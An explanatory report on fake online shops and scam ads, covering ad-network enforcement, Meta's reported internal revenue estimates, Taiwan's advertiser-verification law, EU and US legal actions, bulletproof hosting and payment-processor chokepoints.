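Google presents the change as an improvement in accuracy. It says wrongful suspensions fell by 80 per cent, partly because its software now judges individual ads more precisely (eMarketer, *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*). An honest retailer with one badly worded ad can fix it and keep the others running, but a suspended account brings in no customers. Appeals used to take days or weeks; in November 2025 Google said it was resolving 99 per cent of them within 24 hours.

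But fewer mistakes probably don't explain the whole decline in suspensions. Google suspended 14.3 million fewer accounts than in 2024. If the whole drop came from avoiding mistakes, over 40 per cent of suspensions in 2024 must have been wrong. This is possible, since Google doesn't publish the number of mistakes, but the error rate would be extraordinarily high. More likely, Google also suspended fewer advertisers who had broken its rules, though some of them may have deserved only to lose an ad.

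Removing a single ad doesn't stop a fake shop from running others. The AdLens researchers reported an ad that led to a domain linked to malware. Google removed the ad, but 41 others for the same domain kept running. Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers, wants Google to block such domains outright but concedes that the operators change them often.

Submitting many ads helps operators even when review is very accurate. If a network catches 99 of every 100 fraudulent ads and an operator submits 220, as the ERIAKOS shop did, about two will get through. Those two can keep sending visitors to the shop if the network only removes the other 218, but not if it closes the account after catching the first few. AI makes this more important because an operator can now generate 220 different ads cheaply, and a filter trained on one may miss the next.

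An operator loses almost nothing when an ad network removes one of his ads, but if it closes his account, he may lose the work he put into getting it approved, any money left in it and a good record that took months to build.

A few accounts may also be responsible for much of the fraud. Ten advertisers were behind over half of the scam ads that Gen found, according to TechRadar's *Social advertising is being used to defraud at scale*. In 2025, the Lithuanian organisation Debunk.org, another trusted flagger, got Meta to take down 26,255 Facebook pages. It estimates that they had run 5.9 million ads, or about 225 each, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Reporting the pages takes less work than reporting each ad, though these pages promoted illegal gambling and other frauds as well as scams.

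In *Enabling a safe digital advertising ecosystem*, about its work in 2018, Google described a special effort to pursue the people behind many bad ads and not just the ads. Removing an ad suits an offence such as an exaggerated claim about a shoe's comfort, while a checkout that steals card numbers is a reason to close the account and examine any other accounts that lead to the same server.

Judging ads one at a time doesn't protect honest advertisers from every mistake either. Some advertisers in Britain and the United States received alerts in 2026 that Google had rejected their ads in bulk, but could find nothing wrong with the ads, according to Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads*.

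### What advertiser verification proves

Closing an account achieves little if the operator can open another with a new email address. Advertiser verification is supposed to prevent this. The advertiser submits an identity document or company papers, and the network links the account to that person or company. If the network later suspends the account, it can reject new accounts under the same identity. It can also show users the advertiser's name. On Google, users can see who paid for an ad by clicking the three dots beside it.

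Over 90 per cent of the ads people saw on Google in 2024 came from verified advertisers. Meta wants verified advertisers to provide 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent. Fraudsters have the most reason to stay unverified. In Gen's audit, scam ads made up only 2.8 per cent of Meta's ad impressions, so all of them could still come from unverified advertisers even if Meta reached its target.

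Verification doesn't show that an advertiser is honest or has any goods to sell. It may not even show who is running the ads. A criminal can rent or steal a verified account, in which case the verification documents are genuine but belong to someone else. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* lists hijacked social media accounts among the ways scammers promote fake AI tools.

An advertiser can also be a registered company that does little or no real business. Graphika's *Malicious Commands* describes an Estonian company that paid for Google ads for a fake ChatGPT program. The company had existed since 2019, but public records showed no significant revenue and no employees. It would have passed a check that it existed, and its age might even have counted in its favour. A check of its accounts would have been more likely to raise suspicion.

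Agencies create a different problem, because one verified agency may place ads for hundreds of clients. If the network checks only the agency, people learn little about the shop from the name beside the ad. Responsibility for checking advertisers can also pass from one company to another. When Which? found a fraudulent investment ad on Yahoo, Yahoo said it relied on its partner Taboola, which places ads on other companies' websites, to check advertisers, and on other firms to scan for malicious ads. Which?'s *How scammers use ads to target you on trusted websites* reports that Yahoo removed the ad once it knew about it.

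AI-forged documents weaken any check that relies on uploaded images, as they do when registrars check domain buyers. A network can instead check with the issuing authority, for example by looking up the company in a public register. This exposes invented companies, but it doesn't catch a fraudster who uses a dormant company or a borrowed identity.

The published name doesn't help shoppers much either. Somebody who looked up the advertiser behind the cheap Milwaukee tool box would have learned only that it was called "Millaeke". An unfamiliar name isn't proof of fraud, since many honest resellers advertise brands they don't own. The network can more easily notice a change in what an account advertises. If a bakery's verified account starts advertising power tools at 80 per cent off, the network can pause the ads and ask the bakery whether it placed them.

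## Do ad networks have enough reason to stop scam ads?

An ad network that pauses a suspicious account stops earning money from it. In the break-even model, the example shop pays $30 a day for its 100 visits and makes its operators a $20 profit, so a network that sells those visits earns more from the shop than the fraudsters do. The shop's customers lose at least $50 a day and usually can't claim any of it from the network.

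Ad networks have reasons to stop scam ads. Users who lose money may stop clicking on ads, and honest shops may advertise elsewhere if fake ones keep outbidding them. But this damage builds up slowly, while fraudsters pay for their ads immediately. Checking advertisers also costs money and turns away some honest firms. Even a fake shop that loses an ad auction can increase the network's revenue, because an extra bidder tends to raise the price the winner pays.

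### What Meta expected to earn from scams

In November and December 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta's finance, legal, policy and safety departments. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize and appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view". Outsiders have seen only the parts that Reuters described.

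Late in 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. The estimate covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fake shops. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it.

In a narrower estimate, Meta staff counted only ads with clear signs of fraud. They estimated that these earned about $7 billion a year and that users saw them 15 billion times a day. Gen Digital's audit of Meta's ads in the EU and UK implies only about 13 million views of scam ads a day. Meta has far more users worldwide than in the EU and UK, but not a thousand times more, so the two estimates must count very different things.

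Meta staff also compared this income with the likely penalties. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from ads that carried a "higher legal risk", such as those falsely claiming to represent a consumer brand. Ads for cloned shops fit that description. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and staff concluded in one document that the income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was the company's policy.

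Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 6 per cent by the end of 2026. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Fewer reports may mean fewer scams, but users may also stop reporting if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

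### How certain Meta has to be

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95 per cent. If the software correctly estimated a 90 per cent probability for each of 100 advertisers, Meta would let about 90 fraudsters keep advertising and avoid banning about ten honest firms.

A simple model shows why a network might choose such a high threshold. Let H be what the network loses when it bans an honest advertiser, and L what it loses when it leaves a fraudster alone. A network that minimises its own losses will ban an advertiser if:

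probability of fraud > H ÷ (H + L)

The threshold is 95 per cent if L is one nineteenth of H. Nobody has reported that Meta calculated its threshold this way. The formula includes buyers' losses only if a law, a regulator or angry users make the network bear some of them.

Meta makes suspected fraudsters below the threshold bid more to win an ad auction, which it calls a "penalty bid". If this raised the example shop's cost per visit from $0.30 to $0.40 and the shop still bought 100 visits, Meta would collect $40 a day and the operators would keep $10. At $0.50 a visit, Meta would collect everything the shop made. In practice the shop would win fewer auctions, and Stone said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The penalty therefore deters scams, but it works best against shops that earn little per visitor. A shop that charges its buyers and also steals their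 card details can afford to bid more.

A small advertiser could also promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged it at least eight times, and some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes without being shut down. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to reduce Meta's revenue by more than 0.15 per cent, or about $135 million. That amount, which included revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake, was about 4 per cent of what the legally risky ads earned in six months. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

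Some ads for fake shops may not have broken the rules. In autumn 2024 Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent violated its policies. The rest, including offers of 80 per cent off a designer fashion brand, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Better detection would not have removed such ads, because Meta had no rule against them.

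### A crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta has shown that it can reduce banned ads quickly. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on its platforms in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19 per cent of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent.

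According to Reuters, the team paused its work after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave input. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had asked for more effort against scams everywhere, including in China. At 2024 spending levels, each percentage point was worth about $180 million a year to Meta.

Most Chinese advertisers buy through agencies, and Meta gives the largest agencies special protection. If its software flags one of their ads, the ad keeps running until an employee reviews it, which may take days. The cheapest shop in the break-even model needs far less time to recover its costs. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had spent $28 million in a month on ads that broke its rules. They proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of that spending because closing the rest would have cost too much revenue. Stone said these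 numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### The price of checking every advertiser

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion, so it could exceed the cost of verification. Some of the lost revenue would be money from fraudsters. In 2022 Meta's staff found that 70 per cent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

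A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser. According to one document, Meta found this too expensive, while Stone said the process was too slow. If Meta passed the $20 on to the example shop, the shop would need one more day to break even. An honest shop would pay once, but a fraudster would pay again after each ban unless he could borrow somebody else's account.

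Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020, so a company of this size can evidently afford it. Stone says verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools.

### What Taiwan requires

Taiwan began requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products in 2023, after a rise in ads for investment scams. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 extended the duty to all advertisers, including shops. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the Taipei law firm Winkler Partners, explains the rules, which cover Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

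Since 1 January 2025 these platforms have had to verify the publisher of an ad and whoever pays for it, and to show users who they are. They can choose a method that suits the risk, such as a digital signature, a one-time code or a comparison with a bank account. If the authorities notify a platform of a suspected scam ad, the platform must remove or block the ad within 24 hours and temporarily suspend the advertiser's account. A platform that fails to do this may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.

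The threat of fines worked better than the fines themselves. Meta's staff understood that Taiwan would fine the company $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. They calculated that the total would exceed Meta's profits there and that leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying, so the company complied.

The actual fines were much lower. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported the largest, NT$15 million (about $22,000 a case) for 23 cases in which Meta had not given enough information about advertisers. Taipei Times (2025) reported another of NT$2.5 million for failing to remove ads within 24 hours. Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), counts four fines totaling NT$18.5 million, or about $590,000. Before the new law, Meta earned that much in Taiwan about every 15 hours from ads that broke its rules.

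### What changed in Taiwan

| What changed | By how much | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Scam ads immediately after verification began, in Taiwan and Singapore | down by up to 29% | Meta |
| Ads for investment scams, over about a year | down 96% | Taiwan's digital ministry |
| Ads that impersonated somebody, over about a year | down 94% | Taiwan's digital ministry |
| Monthly losses to investment scams, August 2024 to July 2026 | down 89% | Taiwan's police |
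| Monthly losses to scams through online posts and one-page shops, August 2024 to July 2026 | up 733% | Taiwan's police |

Meta's figure of 29 per cent is the best estimate of what verification did by itself, since its tests measured the immediate effect. The ministry's larger figures also include the effects of other measures, including software it built to scan ads on Meta's platforms and a website where people could report scams. Meta also had an interest in showing a small effect, and the ministry in showing a large one. By July 2026 the website had received more than a million reports and the authorities had got over 500,000 items removed, at a cost of about NT$111 (less than $4) each, according to CNA's *數發部網路詐騙通報破百萬 下架成本降至每件111元* (2026).

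Fraudsters still try to advertise in Taiwan. Meta removed 3.1 million scam ads there and disabled more than 40,000 ad accounts between January and mid-July 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). In September the Ministry of Digital Affairs asked platforms for stricter identity checks on high-risk accounts and better detection of related ones, which suggests that basic verification had not kept out all the banned advertisers.

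### Where the scams went

Some of the scam ads went to other countries. An advertiser on Meta's platforms can choose several countries at once, and Meta's software distributes the ad among them. If an unverified advertiser chose Taiwan, Brazil and India, the rule blocked the ad only in Taiwan, and the software showed it more often in the other two. Meta's experiments confirmed this shift. In March 2025 its staff wrote that the revenue had moved to the remaining countries and that the harm would too. They concluded that only worldwide verification would stop this. Reuters gave no figure for how much of the fraud moved.

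Other scams moved to parts of the internet that the rule did not cover. *數字會說話！「打詐有成」兩年財損狂降71% 一頁式購物暴增733%成新威脅* (魯闍, 2026) reports police data showing that cases involving online posts and one-page shops rose by 56 per cent in two years. A one-page shop sells one or a few products on a single web page. The fraudsters offered pomelos, passion fruit, household goods and electronics, often in the name of a real farm or small business. Many attracted buyers with posts on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Posts are free, and because they don't count as ads, their authors need no verification.

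The 733 per cent increase in losses to posts and one-page shops was small compared with the fall in other fraud losses. For every NT$100 that people in Taiwan lost to telecom and online fraud in August 2024, they lost NT$29 in July 2026. On that scale, losses to posts and one-page shops rose from roughly NT$0.30 to NT$2.60, or about 9 per cent of the July 2026 total. This rise offset only about 3 per cent of the decline in other losses. The average loss per case also grew more than fivefold, so a few large cases may have contributed to the increase. Nobody has shown that the same groups switched from investment ads to fruit ads.

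In Taiwan, compulsory verification coincided with a large fall in investment scams, which depended heavily on ads, but losses in the category that includes fake shops rose. The police data don't separate paid ads from free posts in that category, so they don't show whether fewer fake shops now advertise.

### How Japan ended up without a rule

Japan considered a similar verification rule in 2024 after a wave of scam ads. Meta's staff learned that officials were searching its Ad Library to see how well the company was dealing with them. The staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people used to find scams there, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. After a few months, they went four days in a row without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan didn't make verification compulsory.

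Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, since the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but officials who kept using the same keywords would have seen a much smaller share of scam ads than ordinary users did. Meta added the method to a "playbook" for other countries, which also advised offering voluntary verification first and asking regulators for more time. A regulator can protect itself by checking a random sample of ads, or by keeping its search terms secret and changing them often.

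### The European Commission's case against Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done neither properly for scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, and that Meta lacked adequate measures against fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically.

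The Commission suggests that Meta check advertisers better, make reporting easier, train its reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. Banks could help with fake shops in particular, because they hear from defrauded customers. The Commission's main example, however, is an ad in which a public figure appears to recommend an investment. Its press release doesn't mention shops, but it describes ads that lead to fraudulent pages where people enter their payment details, which would cover many fake shops.

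Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). It said it had removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams and that it already used advertiser verification, among other measures. Meta can now inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision.

The fine could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be more than $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue of over $200 billion. By Meta's own estimates, worldwide verification would cost $2 billion plus up to $9.6 billion of that year's revenue. The maximum fine would therefore exceed the cost of verification, but the Commission has never imposed anything close to it under this law. Its two fines so far were €120 million for X and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu, according to *Brussels charges Meta over scam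 ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Lawsuits in the United States

Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. The state argues that Meta profited from scam ads on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp while telling users that it kept them safe. It is seeking a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). Santa Clara County in California and the Consumer Federation of America filed similar suits earlier in 2026, and the US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025.

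A 1996 federal law generally protects American platforms from liability for what others publish on them. This may be why Rhode Island focuses on Meta's own conduct. It alleges that Meta's AI tools helped create some of the ads and that Meta charged suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested how those tools treat a suspicious advertiser. He paid agencies $30 or less per account to run ads that promised a weekly return of 10 per cent. Meta's software offered ten new versions, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He ran his own instead, which reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's system didn't let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, where he would have needed verification.

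Stanciuc reports two examples from Rhode Island's complaint, a supposed cure for Alzheimer's disease and a stock-trading scam, and neither is a fake shop. The state's argument could still apply to a fake shop if Meta's tools had written the shop's ads. Meta has called the earlier Reuters reporting selective and says it fights fraud aggressively. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

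### Who could have to pay

Other laws differ in whom they make responsible and in whether they cover fake shops.

| Law | Who could have to pay, and for what | Status | Does it cover fake shops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment services regulation | platforms, which would repay banks for refunds to victims if they knew of a scam and left it up | agreed provisionally in November 2025; applies after a transition period | mostly not |
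| UK Online Safety Act | the largest platforms and search engines, for failing to prevent fraudulent ads | law since 2023; at the start of 2026 the duty on ads still awaited a code of practice | yes |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | banks, telecom companies and platforms, for failing to take reasonable steps against scams | law since February 2025; duties begin once the government designates each industry | yes |
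| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | platforms, for ignoring the government's codes or orders | in force since 2024 | yes |

The EU payment rules would affect a network's incentives most directly, because the platform would repay an actual loss. But a platform can owe a bank only what the bank has refunded, and the new right to a refund mainly protects people tricked by somebody posing as their bank, which is not what happens to a shopper who pays a fake shop for boots. The regulation also requires large platforms to check that anyone advertising financial services is licensed to sell them. Selling boots requires no such licence, so this check can't stop a fake shop.

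The British law covers ordinary fraud as well as investment scams, and Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most victims of domestic bank transfer scams, up to £85,000, with the sender's and receiver's banks sharing the cost. Platforms do not contribute to these refunds, although a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of payment scam losses in 2023.

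Australia's framework defines a scam broadly enough to include a fake shop. Victims can claim compensation from a company that contributed to their loss by breaching its duties, and fines can exceed A$50 million. Singapore's maximum fine for ignoring an order is much smaller, at S$1 million. But its rules include a code for online shopping, which covers Facebook's ads as well as marketplaces. Singapore's government told Reuters that it would widen its verification rules and that scammers still used Meta's platforms the most.

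### Would liability hurt small traders?

A network that has to pay for fraud may start rejecting anyone it can't easily check. In the model above, liability raises L, the cost of leaving a fraudster alone. If L rose from H/19 to H/4, the threshold for a ban would fall from 95 to 80 per cent. The network would then ban all 100 advertisers it considered 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, including the ten honest ones.

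Some laws reduce what a platform could lose by closing an honest shop. If a platform suspends an account to comply with Taiwan's anti-fraud act, the account's owner can't sue it for damages, although the platform may have to pay for a scam it leaves up. New shops would suffer most, because they have no record with the network and look more like fraudsters than established shops do.

Nobody appears to have measured how many honest traders lost their accounts because of Taiwan's law. King of Computer Media complains that Meta's AI locks people out with no way to appeal, but gives no numbers and doesn't connect the problem to the law. Meta estimates that it could lose 4.8 per cent of its revenue from unverified advertisers, but that estimate doesn't separate fraudsters from honest firms that lack the right papers.

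The design of a law makes a large difference to how platforms treat honest advertisers. In Taiwan, a platform must compensate victims only if it fails to act on a suspected scam ad it knows about, so it doesn't have to reject every unfamiliar shop in advance. It may still remove an honest ad after a mistaken report, because leaving the ad up while it investigates is riskier. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring platforms to give reasons when they remove an ad or suspend an account, and to offer an appeal. A fast appeal matters more to a small shop than to a large one, which can survive a week without ads.

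Small traders also suffer when networks do too little, as the Taiwanese farms and shops did when fraudsters used their names. Verification that takes a few minutes would harm such a trader far less than a fake shop in its name, as long as the network gave honest applicants a quick way to correct mistakes.

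## Can payment firms, hosts and shop software providers cut off whole networks?

An operator who loses an advertising account can post for free or try another ad network. But the shop still needs software and a server, and it needs a merchant account if it charges cards. Operators save money by sharing these among many shops, so one company can sometimes close hundreds of shops at once. Software and servers are fairly easy to replace. Merchant accounts are harder to replace, so payment firms are best placed to stop shops that charge their customers, but they can do much less about shops that only steal card numbers.

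### 20,000 shops on one platform

In March 2026 Malwarebytes described the network of more than 20,000 domains that shared 36 IP addresses. Many of the shops had the same text in the browser tab, "Unrivaled selection only for you". They used two designs, with small changes that made them look like six templates. All the shops ran on WordPress with software from Sellvia, a legitimate American company that supplies ready-made stores, product catalogues and payment processing. Its customers are dropshippers, who pass each order to a supplier that sends the goods.

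Each address served more than 550 domains on average, so Malwarebytes thinks that disrupting a few servers could take thousands of shops offline. That would be an efficient defence if all the shops were fraudulent, but some may be honest. Malwarebytes reports no test purchases, Sellvia's honest customers can use the same designs and product pictures, and a company that hosts its customers' stores may put hundreds of honest ones on a single address. The similarities are good evidence that the shops share a supplier, but weaker evidence that they all cheat their buyers.

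Sellvia could judge the shops better than an outsider, because it knows who pays for each shop and may be able to see whether orders reach a supplier.

### What other software providers can do

Some platforms seem to have mostly fraudulent customers. In 2024 Netcraft judged more than 66 per cent of the sites on SHOPYY to be fake stores. Blocking every SHOPYY shop would have removed many fake ones, but up to a third of those blocked might have been honest. The platform itself could be more selective by looking for brand names its customers don't own, catalogues copied from other shops, and payment details from accounts it has already closed.

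A platform can also close the store behind a domain. The shoe store that CloudSEK followed across 75 domains kept the same store number throughout, so its platform could have stopped it on all of them by closing that one store. But a platform would lose much of its income if it closed most of its stores, so it has the same conflict of interest as an ad network.

Operators can also change their software. According to Marx, BogusBazaar's shops moved to WooCommerce from two other free programs, Zen Cart and OpenCart. DoppelCart's shops used 27 backends, so no single provider could have closed the network.

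IntelFusions' *118,000 fake shops steal cards and bank one-time codes* (2026) explains that some DoppelCart clones loaded their product photographs directly from the real retailer's server. When a shopper opened one of these clones, their browser requested the pictures from the retailer and usually included the clone's address. A platform that hosts thousands of real retailers could search these requests for unfamiliar domains and find clones before anyone complained. Operators could avoid detection by copying the pictures to their own server, but the method would work against those who haven't.

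### Fibergrid, a host for 16,700 fake shops

A "bulletproof" host ignores complaints about its customers. Netcraft's *Fibergrid*, published in April 2026, describes one with 16,700 active fake shops on servers connected to it. Fake shops made up nearly 70 per cent of the attacks that Netcraft disrupted there in the previous year. Netcraft also examined domains that were registered over little more than 24 hours in March and pointed at Fibergrid. It listed nine fake shops, with brands such as Timberland and Brooks, and saw no legitimate site.

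Such a host is especially useful to shops that rely on search results, because they have to stay online until visitors find them.

Fibergrid controls about a million internet addresses worth $20 million to $25 million. They came from AFRINIC, which allocates addresses in Africa. In 2019 the news site MyBroadband alleged that a former AFRINIC executive had helped improperly transfer African addresses to offshore companies, and Netcraft says Fibergrid's three blocks of addresses were among them. AFRINIC requires holders to justify their addresses with services that originate in its region, and Fibergrid says it is based in the Seychelles.

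Netcraft tested this by measuring how long Fibergrid's servers took to answer computers in known locations. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a server that answers within a one-millisecond round trip can be at most about 100 kilometres away. Netcraft located 2,809 addresses with high confidence, and none was in Africa. The United States had 1,122, the United Kingdom 606 and the Netherlands 544. The sample is tiny compared with the million addresses involved, but it gives AFRINIC a reason to investigate.

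Fibergrid's ownership is hard to trace. Netcraft linked the host to nine separately numbered networks and a long list of companies, most of them British. In one group of ten British hosting companies, the same eight people took turns as directors. Until 2024, registering a company in Britain cost only £12. If one of these companies is persuaded to close an account, the same shops may reappear on another company's network.

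Other organizations could still cut Fibergrid off. The networks that connect it to the rest of the internet could refuse its traffic, and AFRINIC could take back the addresses. Police could also seize its servers in Europe and North America. In 2023 American and European police seized the servers of another bulletproof host, Lolek Hosted, and arrested five administrators. Europol said Lolek Hosted's customers had included fictitious online shops, The Hacker News reported.

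Seizing servers closes every shop on them at once, but operators who have copies of their templates can rent space elsewhere. Takedowns of single sites have achieved less. Netcraft first had a site removed from Fibergrid in 2018, and eight years later Fibergrid was hosting more than 16,000 fake shops.

### How a shop gets paid by card

Before a shop can charge cards, it needs a merchant account, either directly from an acquirer or through a payment firm that works with one. In a statement on a 2026 case, two FTC commissioners say these firms must find out who the merchant is, where it is and what it sells, and check whether it is on a list of merchants that the card networks have excluded for misconduct.

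When a shopper pays $50 for boots, the shop sends the card number and the amount to its acquirer. The acquirer passes them through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer approves or refuses the payment, usually within seconds. The money moves later, often the next day.

If the boots never arrive, the shopper can ask the issuer for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The acquirer then has to return the $50 and recover it from the shop. If the shop has disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss, so it has a much stronger reason to reject fraudsters than a registrar or an ad network does.

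Acquirers therefore often hold back part of a risky merchant's income. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes keeping 10 per cent for 90 to 180 days as common practice. The example shop in the break-even model sells $50 of goods a day, so this would cut its daily profit from $20 to $15 until the acquirer released the money. If the acquirer closed the account after 30 days, the operators could lose the $150 held back by then.

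An acquirer that closes a merchant's account for fraud also reports the merchant to a termination list, such as Mastercard's MATCH. Other acquirers check MATCH before they accept a new merchant.

### How fraudsters replace a lost account

A termination list works only if the fraudster applies under a listed name. Many fraudsters use a front merchant, a company that exists mainly to hold an account for somebody else. Others send their sales through an existing business's account. Mastercard (2025) warns that criminals also break into honest merchants' accounts and use them for scams.

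Some payment intermediaries have allegedly helped fraudulent businesses. In September 2026 Humboldt Merchant Services agreed to pay $12 million to settle FTC allegations that it processed payments for more than 1,000 shell companies. The FTC's announcement, reprinted in San Bernardino American News' *FTC Takes Action Against Payment Processor Humboldt Merchant Services* (2026), says the shell companies' accounts typically had chargeback rates almost ten times what the card networks consider excessive. Humboldt allegedly also moved some accounts to a bank number with a lower-risk profile so that issuers would approve more payments. The companies behind the shells billed people without permission. The announcement doesn't mention fake shops, but a fake shop could use the same kind of account.

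The settlement is less than $12,000 per shell company. McCoy and colleagues found that intermediaries might charge risky merchants 10 per cent or more of their sales. At that rate, $120,000 of sales per shell company would bring in enough fees to cover the settlement. The ban on serving such merchants may therefore hurt Humboldt more than the payment. The ban also covers new online sellers whose only business address is a rented mailbox.

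A ban helps only if the processor obeys it. In May 2026 a court ordered the processor Cliq and two executives to pay $6.5 million for violating a 2015 order. They had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on a Mastercard list, according to LexBlog (2026). The FTC says they also failed to investigate merchants whose chargebacks consistently exceeded the order's limits.

Another processor, Nuvei, agreed in September to pay $4.85 million and to stop serving certain sellers of technical support, the FTC announced. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) says the recent cases put more pressure on processors to know their merchants before approving them.

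### Three banks behind 95 per cent of spam sales

The best evidence that payments are a chokepoint comes from an older trade, the sale of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software through spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They grouped the advertised shops by affiliate programme, the organisation that supplied the storefronts and handled payment. They then placed more than 100 orders and traced 76 payments to the acquirers.

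Only 13 banks handled the 76 payments, and three served the programmes behind more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods. The researchers hadn't bought from every shop, so they assumed that shops in the same programme used the same bank. Their orders supported that assumption, with two exceptions.

Banks were also much harder for the sellers to replace than other services. A domain cost less than $1 in bulk, and a virtual server at a bulletproof host cost as little as $30 a month. The researchers found nobody who would provide a merchant account in under five days. If ten of the example shops shared an account, their operators would lose $1,000 in profit over five days without it, but would pay only $50 for ten new domains.

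Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared. The researchers suggested that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to a list of the banks involved, because the issuers could update the list faster than the sellers could find new banks. This might also have blocked payments to honest merchants at those banks.

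Unlike most fake shops, the spam sellers usually delivered something. Levchenko and colleagues note that a seller that didn't deliver would face chargebacks and risk losing its account. Fake shops should therefore lose accounts faster than the spam sellers did, and need to replace them more often.

### What happened when brand owners complained

From late 2011, brand owners tested this idea on a large scale. They bought their own products from illegal sellers, used the payment records to identify the merchant accounts, and complained to the card networks. The networks could fine acquirers that kept serving these merchants.

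To follow the effects, McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders over two years with 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes, through 30 banks. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. Most of the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days. After a programme stopped using an account, the researchers looked at what happened when they next ordered from that programme.

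| Next order from the same programme | After 185 accounts with no complaint | After 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced many sellers to change banks, but overall, sellers with complaints were about as likely to stop taking orders as those without. Software orders stopped succeeding in 38 per cent of cases where an account had drawn complaints, compared with 18 per cent where it had not. For pharmacies the figures were 13 and 18 per cent, so complaints did not seem to put them out of business. The software result rests on only 16 accounts, but messages from the sellers support it. One wrote on a Russian forum that "all OEM affiliate programs have closed", referring to the pirated software trade.

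McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because one manufacturer pursued every programme and complained about each new account. The pharmacies faced less consistent pressure, but a forced change of bank could still cost a programme its holdback, which in many cases may have exceeded $1 million. An undercover purchase cost the brand owner only a few tens of dollars.

Sellers tried to keep undercover buyers out, but this also drove away real customers. After one pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo ID, a person who advertised for it said only about 10 per cent of his orders went through. At that rate, the example shop would take in $5 a day and still spend $30 on visits.

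Two software programmes kept their bank accounts by removing the complaining manufacturer's products and selling other companies' software. Fake shops with invented brands have a similar advantage. Other sellers misdescribed their business to acquirers. After Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies, the share of pharmacy payments with the wrong business code rose from about 10 per cent to almost 50 per cent and later to nearly 70.

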